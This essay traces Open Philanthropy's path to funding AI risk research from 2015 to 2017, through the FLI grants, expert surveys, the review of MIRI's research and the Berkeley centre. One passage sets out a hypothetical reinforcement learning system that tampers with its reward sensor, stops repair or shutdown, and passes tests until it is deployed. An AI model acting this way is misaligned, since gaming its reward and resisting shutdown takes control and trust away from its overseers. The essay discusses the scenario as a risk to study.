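Much of the document concerns near-term matters such as unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving car crashes. The long-term part covers the value alignment problem and ways to build a system that does not resist being switched off. Russell and colleagues argue that this research is worthwhile even if human-level AI is unlikely in the foreseeable future, just as it is worthwhile to insure a home against a fire that probably won't happen. They also quote an earlier panel of AI researchers who reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research on it.

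### What the open letter left out

The open letter was public by 11 January, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 signatories. Over 8,000 people eventually signed. The text of the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and attaches the list of priorities. It does not mention superintelligence, human extinction or Bostrom's book, so people could easily sign it for other reasons. One early signatory wrote in The Conversation that research was needed on, for example, how to share prosperity with people whom AI puts out of work.

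The letter and what Karnofsky heard from the conference convinced him that his earlier guess about strong hidden counterarguments was wrong, though he did not read the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" and made AI risk one of its priorities, below biosecurity.

GiveWell's staff were unsure how many signatories wanted research on losing control of advanced AI, but they thought the letter strengthened the case either way. If the signatories did want it, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, their signing without a public disclaimer suggested that people well placed to examine the risk were not paying attention, which was also worrying.

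This is a weak argument. If the staff would have become more worried whatever the signatories believed, the signatures were not really evidence. The argument also leaves out anyone who had considered the risk, thought it remote, and signed because the rest of the letter was reasonable. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, seems to have been one of them. He signed, but told Inverse that malevolent AI was not urgent and was something to think about over 50 or 100 years.

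### Musk's gift and the 37 projects

On 15 January Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, which appeared in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). So the letter's broad wording had attracted a large donation within days.

The institute planned to award about $6 million in a first round and invited short proposals by 1 March. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. Expert reviewers picked roughly the best quarter, and those applicants had until 17 May to send full proposals. A panel made the final choices in late June. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in planned awards, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants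 Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

The winners included Russell and others who wanted AI systems to learn what people value by watching how they behave. MIRI received money for a project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests, and a team at Carnegie Mellon was funded to make AI systems explain their decisions. Other teams studied autonomous weapons and the economy. About £1 million went to a joint project of the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

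Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. It had followed the competition closely because the events that convinced Karnofsky, and Musk's gift in particular, might have meant that the cause was no longer neglected. The applications suggested that it still was. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, and that this was the first formal call for mainstream academic research on AI safety. The staff feared that talented people would lose interest in the field if their first applications were rejected. Musk's money also had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, so it did not suit one-year and two-year projects.

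The staff complained that the institute had led them to expect more very strong proposals than they found. They also objected that it had told finalists requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may be one reason some strong applicants withdrew and deep learning was under-represented. The staff were not detached judges, and they disclosed this at length. Muehlhauser now worked for GiveWell, and MIRI's new director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

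Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* reviewed the programme's first year and a half. The institute credited the whole programme with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Most of this would have happened without Open Philanthropy, whose money probably made the difference for about eight of the 37 projects. Six of those eight had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy's adviser Dario Amodei, who sat on the review panel, had championed 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four won grants.

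Daniel Dewey, by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and nine more were promising. His assessment was not flattering, although he had helped to run the competition and so was not an independent judge. Eight grants had gone to people or groups within effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy's staff had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant. That possibility makes the 300 applications weaker evidence of concern about AI than they first appear, since academics apply for money in many fields that do not worry them.

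### What AI researchers thought

By early 2015 Karnofsky had a new explanation for the experts' silence. He now thought that nobody was an expert on the risks of advanced AI, because these risks mix technical and social questions, do not correspond to any recognisable near-term problem, and do not fall naturally within any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

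Much of this is true, but it is also convenient for anyone who already agrees with Bostrom. People who find an idea unconvincing rarely spend ten years studying it, so those who have thought about it most will usually be believers. AI researchers also had relevant knowledge of how far their field was from machines like the ones Bostrom described.

Etzioni tried to measure their opinion. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with long and distinguished careers. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty people answered:

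| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the experts about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Bostrom had never said that superintelligence was close, and he thought the dates in his own surveys were too early. They argued that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

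They were right about the question, and a danger 30 years away can still be worth preparing for. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But their use of this figure also needs care, because "on balance bad" covers outcomes far milder than extinction. In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not concede the main point.

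AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a larger survey from the same year with better questions, found that the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would be extremely bad overall. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and only 11% thought the field already gave safety too much priority. But after reading a description of the problem of badly aligned goals, 63% said working on it now was less valuable or much less valuable than working on other problems in the field, according to the blog Slate Star Codex. Only about 8% said it was more valuable.

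An invitation-only conference could not have revealed these proportions. The organisers chose whom to ask, about a quarter of the people in the photograph already belonged to groups concerned with existential risk, and anyone who thought the subject ridiculous had good reason not to attend. But Karnofsky's 2012 inference was about whether a strong counterargument existed, and testing that does not require a representative sample. If most AI researchers had known of a decisive objection, Mitchell, Sutton or Dietterich would probably have known it too, and either the conference or the public debate over Bostrom's book should have brought it out. The evidence from San Juan on this narrower question was fairly good, and the later survey supports it.

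The survey gives less support to his guess of June 2014 that the inactivity came from neglect. Many researchers apparently accepted that the risk was real but still thought other work should come first, which is fairly close to confidence that action was not needed yet. In August 2015, GiveWell's staff had acknowledged that later researchers, with a clearer view of the danger, might make early work redundant, but they answered that a research field can take many years to mature and that nobody could be sure of having those years. Many researchers in Bostrom's surveys had given a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within a decade.

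## The 2016 decision and the first grant to MIRI

AI risk became one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas in 2015, but Karnofsky was not yet sure how good a cause it was for a new funder. Over the following months, his staff helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants programme, then engaged Daniel Dewey to map the people and money in the field. Karnofsky recalled in his Open Philanthropy essay that he also came to expect powerful AI sooner than before. In May 2016, he announced that AI risk would be a "major priority" for the year.

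In practice this meant senior staff time, which was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky planned to spend more of it on AI than on any other cause, though he was not sure he would find large grants to make that year. He described the decision as hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed enormously. This was nearly the opposite of GiveWell's original approach, which was to look for proven programmes.

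### A 10% chance within 20 years

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a broader idea than Bostrom's superintelligence, because a system could change the world without beating people at everything. He gave three examples of what would probably qualify:

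- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other revolutionary technology.
- AI that could do most of the jobs people had in 2016, at about the same cost.
- AI that is itself the revolutionary technology, for instance in surveillance or weapons.

He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

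Karnofsky did not rely much on Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers, because he thought people had answered without much thought. He put more weight on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three friends who worked on machine learning, about the remaining technical obstacles. Most of these discussions had no written record, and he admitted that he could not expect his post to convince many people.

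This is little public evidence for such an important number. Karnofsky wrote that without it, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. Ten years later, the number looks cautious. By late 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks within a few years. Such AI would almost certainly count as transformative, and Karnofsky's 20-year window runs until 2036. The group expects faster progress than many other forecasters, but even a much more conservative forecast would be consistent with "at least 10%".

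### The case under the three criteria

In a companion post for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project, Karnofsky argued that the stakes of AI risk were high enough to make up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". The staff had considered changes to US policy that could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If Open Philanthropy's funding were certain to bring about a change worth $300 billion a year, a cause with a 10% chance of mattering would have the same expected value only if the difference between a good and a bad outcome were $3 trillion a year. That was about 4% of the world's economic output in 2016. With a 1% chance, the difference would have to be $30 trillion a year, or about 40%.

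A change on the scale of the industrial revolution could easily make a difference of 4%, and a global catastrophe could make a difference of 40%. But the calculation assumes that money is equally likely to make that difference in both causes. If a grant is a hundred times less likely to change what happens with AI than to change a policy, the required difference rises from $3 trillion to $300 trillion a year, about four times what the world produces. Karnofsky's case therefore depended less on the 10% than on whether anyone could do useful work.

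He was mainly worried about misuse, such as by a dictator or a terrorist group with technology that AI had helped to develop, and about accidents, in which a system pursues the wrong goal. His example of a system that could cause an accident was a reinforcement learning program, like the one DeepMind had trained to play Atari games by rewarding it for a high score. A much more capable program with access to the outside world might discover that it could get the maximum reward forever by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, and then stopping anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the program off. The program might not find this strategy until it was already very capable and in use, so it could pass every test beforehand.

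Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. He gave less priority to unemployment and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually and to do less extreme damage.

On neglectedness, he noted that Musk was now putting his time and money into OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, and said he knew of no other private funder on that scale. Most groups working on AI risk had links to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research. A year later, Dewey (2017) reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that hardly any other funders had joined, although the publicity might well have attracted them.

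Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He used to think that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be irrelevant. He now took this less seriously, partly because 20 years left less time for AI to change, and partly because researchers had shown him specific problems they could start on. These included teaching a system what people value by letting it observe them, stopping it from seizing control of its own rewards, and getting it to notice when a situation is very different from its training.

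He added that even if this research proved useless, it would train people who might do something useful later. This is a reasonable argument for a young field, but a funder could use it to defend almost any grant to a capable researcher. Karnofsky saw part of this problem and thought the field would grow best if the work was at least plausibly useful in itself.

### Twenty-five conversations

Karnofsky and his staff also asked to speak with 35 AI researchers whom they did not already know well, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. They had spoken with 25 by the time he wrote. About three-quarters of these were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies, and the rest were students and junior researchers.

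The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the subject but seemed to support Open Philanthropy's general aims. A few prominent people whom the staff suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk. The conversations are weak evidence that AI researchers agreed with Karnofsky, because ten of the 35 are missing, perhaps including the most critical ones. They are better evidence for his 2015 conclusion that most researchers had not thought about the problem enough to have a strong argument against him.

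Karnofsky listed several ways he might be wrong. His closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber" that made the cause seem more important than it was. More publicity about AI risk might lead to bad press coverage and premature regulation, which could turn AI researchers against the subject. Well-funded AI companies might do all the necessary work themselves. And planning for such a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile. He thought the risk was worth taking anyway, and promised to review the decision in about a year.

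### Matthews and the "rounding error"

Dylan Matthews, a journalist who had often written favourably about effective altruism, had already complained about something like an echo chamber in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). That summer he had attended the Effective Altruism Global conference at a Google campus in Mountain View, California, where Bostrom, Musk, Russell and MIRI's Nate Soares discussed AI on the main panel. Matthews wrote that the movement had begun with global poverty but was increasingly about funding computer science research. He suspected that the movement's many computer scientists had talked themselves into this. Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

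When Matthews objected, the usual answer was that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk "still trumps global poverty", because so many people could live in the future. Ball (2021) quotes this exchange in *My expected value is bigger than yours*. Matthews replied that the probabilities in this argument were made up. Suppose there could be 10⁵² future lives. If a $1,000 donation to MIRI lowers the risk of extinction by about 10⁻¹⁷, it saves an expected 10³⁵ lives. If it lowers the risk by a number nearly fifty orders of magnitude smaller, it saves practically nobody. Matthews did not believe anyone could tell which was true.

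In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander answered that the smaller number is absurd. He calculated that an event with that probability would be less likely than a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all hitting a researcher who had won the lottery twice, while Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders also tied for the presidency.

Being unsure which of the two numbers is right does not help Matthews's case much either. If each is equally likely, the donation still saves half of 10³⁵ lives in expectation, so he must be almost certain of the smaller number to defeat the argument. But the argument is hard to defeat because even a small chance of the larger number is enough to support it. This is the same flaw as in Pascal's mugging, and it is a good reason to distrust the argument.

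MIRI's leaders had already rejected this argument in 2012, and Open Philanthropy did not rely on it either. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) adds that its staff would have worked on something else if they had thought a disaster very unlikely. Karnofsky had come to believe that the staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute could generally give reasons for assigning the main scenarios a probability of "at least 1%" or "at least 10%".

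Part of the confusion came from Bostrom's remark on the panel that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk. He later told MIRI that he had meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world, which is tiny even if the danger is large. He compared it to volunteering for a presidential campaign. The reply is fair if the whole effort has a decent chance of success. A 10% chance of transformative AI does not establish that, and in 2015 there was very little evidence either way.

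Matthews had still reported the conference accurately. Another attendee confirmed in the comments on Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* that people there did argue from tiny probabilities. Carey had a better answer to the charge of self-interest, which was that critics call people who worry about AI self-serving if they are computer scientists and uninformed if they are not. Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that people focused on AI were a minority in the movement, which that year's survey of members supports. They also wrote that dismissing the suffering of the poor was "not defensible".

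In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes that it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong not to take the technology seriously. He had assumed that if AI was such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. Karnofsky had made much the same mistake in 2012. Matthews now works for Open Philanthropy under its new name, so he is not a neutral judge, but after the progress of the past few years it is hard to dispute that AI was worth taking seriously in 2015. That does not settle whether the money spent on AI risk did more good than it would have done for the poor.

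### The review of MIRI's research

MIRI was an obvious candidate for a grant because it worked only on AI risk and could use more money. But it was very hard to judge. Its main research programme, Agent Foundations, studied mathematically how an ideally reliable reasoning system would work, and it did not fit within any one academic field. Open Philanthropy therefore set up an unusually thorough review, led by Nick Beckstead, by then one of its programme officers.

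MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly good. Four dealt with logical uncertainty. For example, a person who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi can reasonably say there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, although the answer is already fixed. An AI will often face questions that it could answer in principle but has no time to work out, and MIRI wanted a theory of what probabilities the AI should assign to the possible answers. The fifth dealt with reflective reasoning, or how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

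The review had several parts:

- Two of four technical advisers read each of the four written papers in detail. The advisers were Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked with MIRI before.
- Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous.
- The last result, called logical induction, was not written up yet, so MIRI presented it to Dewey and Christiano in person.
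- Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme and why it might make AI safer.

Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risk, although some thought the solutions could be useful. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky had given AI risk such a high priority because of that scenario, so their view gave him a reason to doubt MIRI, the cause's oldest charity. The leading AI systems of 2026 all use deep learning, which makes the advisers' doubts look more justified.

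The reviewers also found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Summarising the advisers' view, Open Philanthropy compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a student with a supervisor would do substantially better. The five results were only part of MIRI's research, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, to see what another new researcher might contribute. Even so, the verdict was harsh for an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015.

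One paper did impress its outside reviewer, who thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on getting a proof-checking program to reason about its own logic.

MIRI had predicted that, without much more time to discuss the work, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the bad reviews are only weak evidence against the research. But a prediction like this also makes it very difficult for anyone to show that the research is bad, the sort of problem Karnofsky had complained about in 2012. The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar suggests that outsiders could recognise good work when it was close enough to an established field. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem and could not think of a much better test.

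The reviewers had their own loyalties. The four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed a research programme much closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's. On the other side, Dewey had been a research associate at MIRI, and Christiano, who had collaborated with it, was the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy thought he might be more optimistic because he understood the problem better. He had thought about it the longest, but people who spend years on a line of research also tend to be those who liked it from the start.

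### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of the review, and instead gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. Its staff thought they could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million. They chose an amount meant to show that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

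The staff had several reasons to give MIRI something. Their judgement might be wrong, since MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was qualified to assess the results. If the research was better than it looked, other funders were unlikely to notice. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about making AI safe, and the staff wanted some people in the field to look for ways the standard approaches could fail. In May, MIRI had started a second research programme, based on machine learning, which might turn out better than the first.

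Some of the money was a reward for past work. MIRI had written about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and the advisers and staff agreed that it deserved some support for that work. MIRI had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought it fair to pay for that.

The staff also criticized MIRI for having little contact with mainstream academia and almost no practical experience of machine learning. MIRI had helped to create the cause of value alignment, but the staff believed its undiplomatic communication had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

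MIRI announced the grant in September 2016 as its largest ever. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. In its defence, it mainly argued that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to logical induction, which it considered much more important and had not yet published.

### Berkeley and the 2017 renewal

About a week earlier, on 29 August, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) had announced that Open Philanthropy would give Stuart Russell $5,555,550 over five years to start the centre at Berkeley. The grant was eleven times the size of MIRI's, but it covered a longer period, so it was only a little more than twice as large per year.

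The reasons were also quite different. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes Russell as more focused on reducing AI risk than any comparably senior mainstream academic known to Open Philanthropy's staff. The staff thought that a centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science and help students and researchers move into the field. New academic centres had often helped philanthropists build fields before. The staff gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

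Neither part of this forecast measures whether the research would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy judged MIRI largely by the papers it had written and Russell largely by his position and what he might build. This makes sense if the main need was for more people, since a well-known professor could attract them more easily than MIRI could. But the two grants don't show whose research the staff would have preferred if they had judged both the same way.

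In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed MIRI's grant with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. That was slightly more than Berkeley was getting and close to the sum Open Philanthropy had refused the year before. Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI after two years, but acted sooner because of a single very positive review of logical induction.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on whether mathematical statements are true. It adjusts the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants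 in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left the staff sceptical, but the staff were now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One enthusiast among many doubters can be enough reason for a funder that practises hits-based giving to more than double a grant, though it would be a poor reason for a funder that wants its projects to work most of the time.
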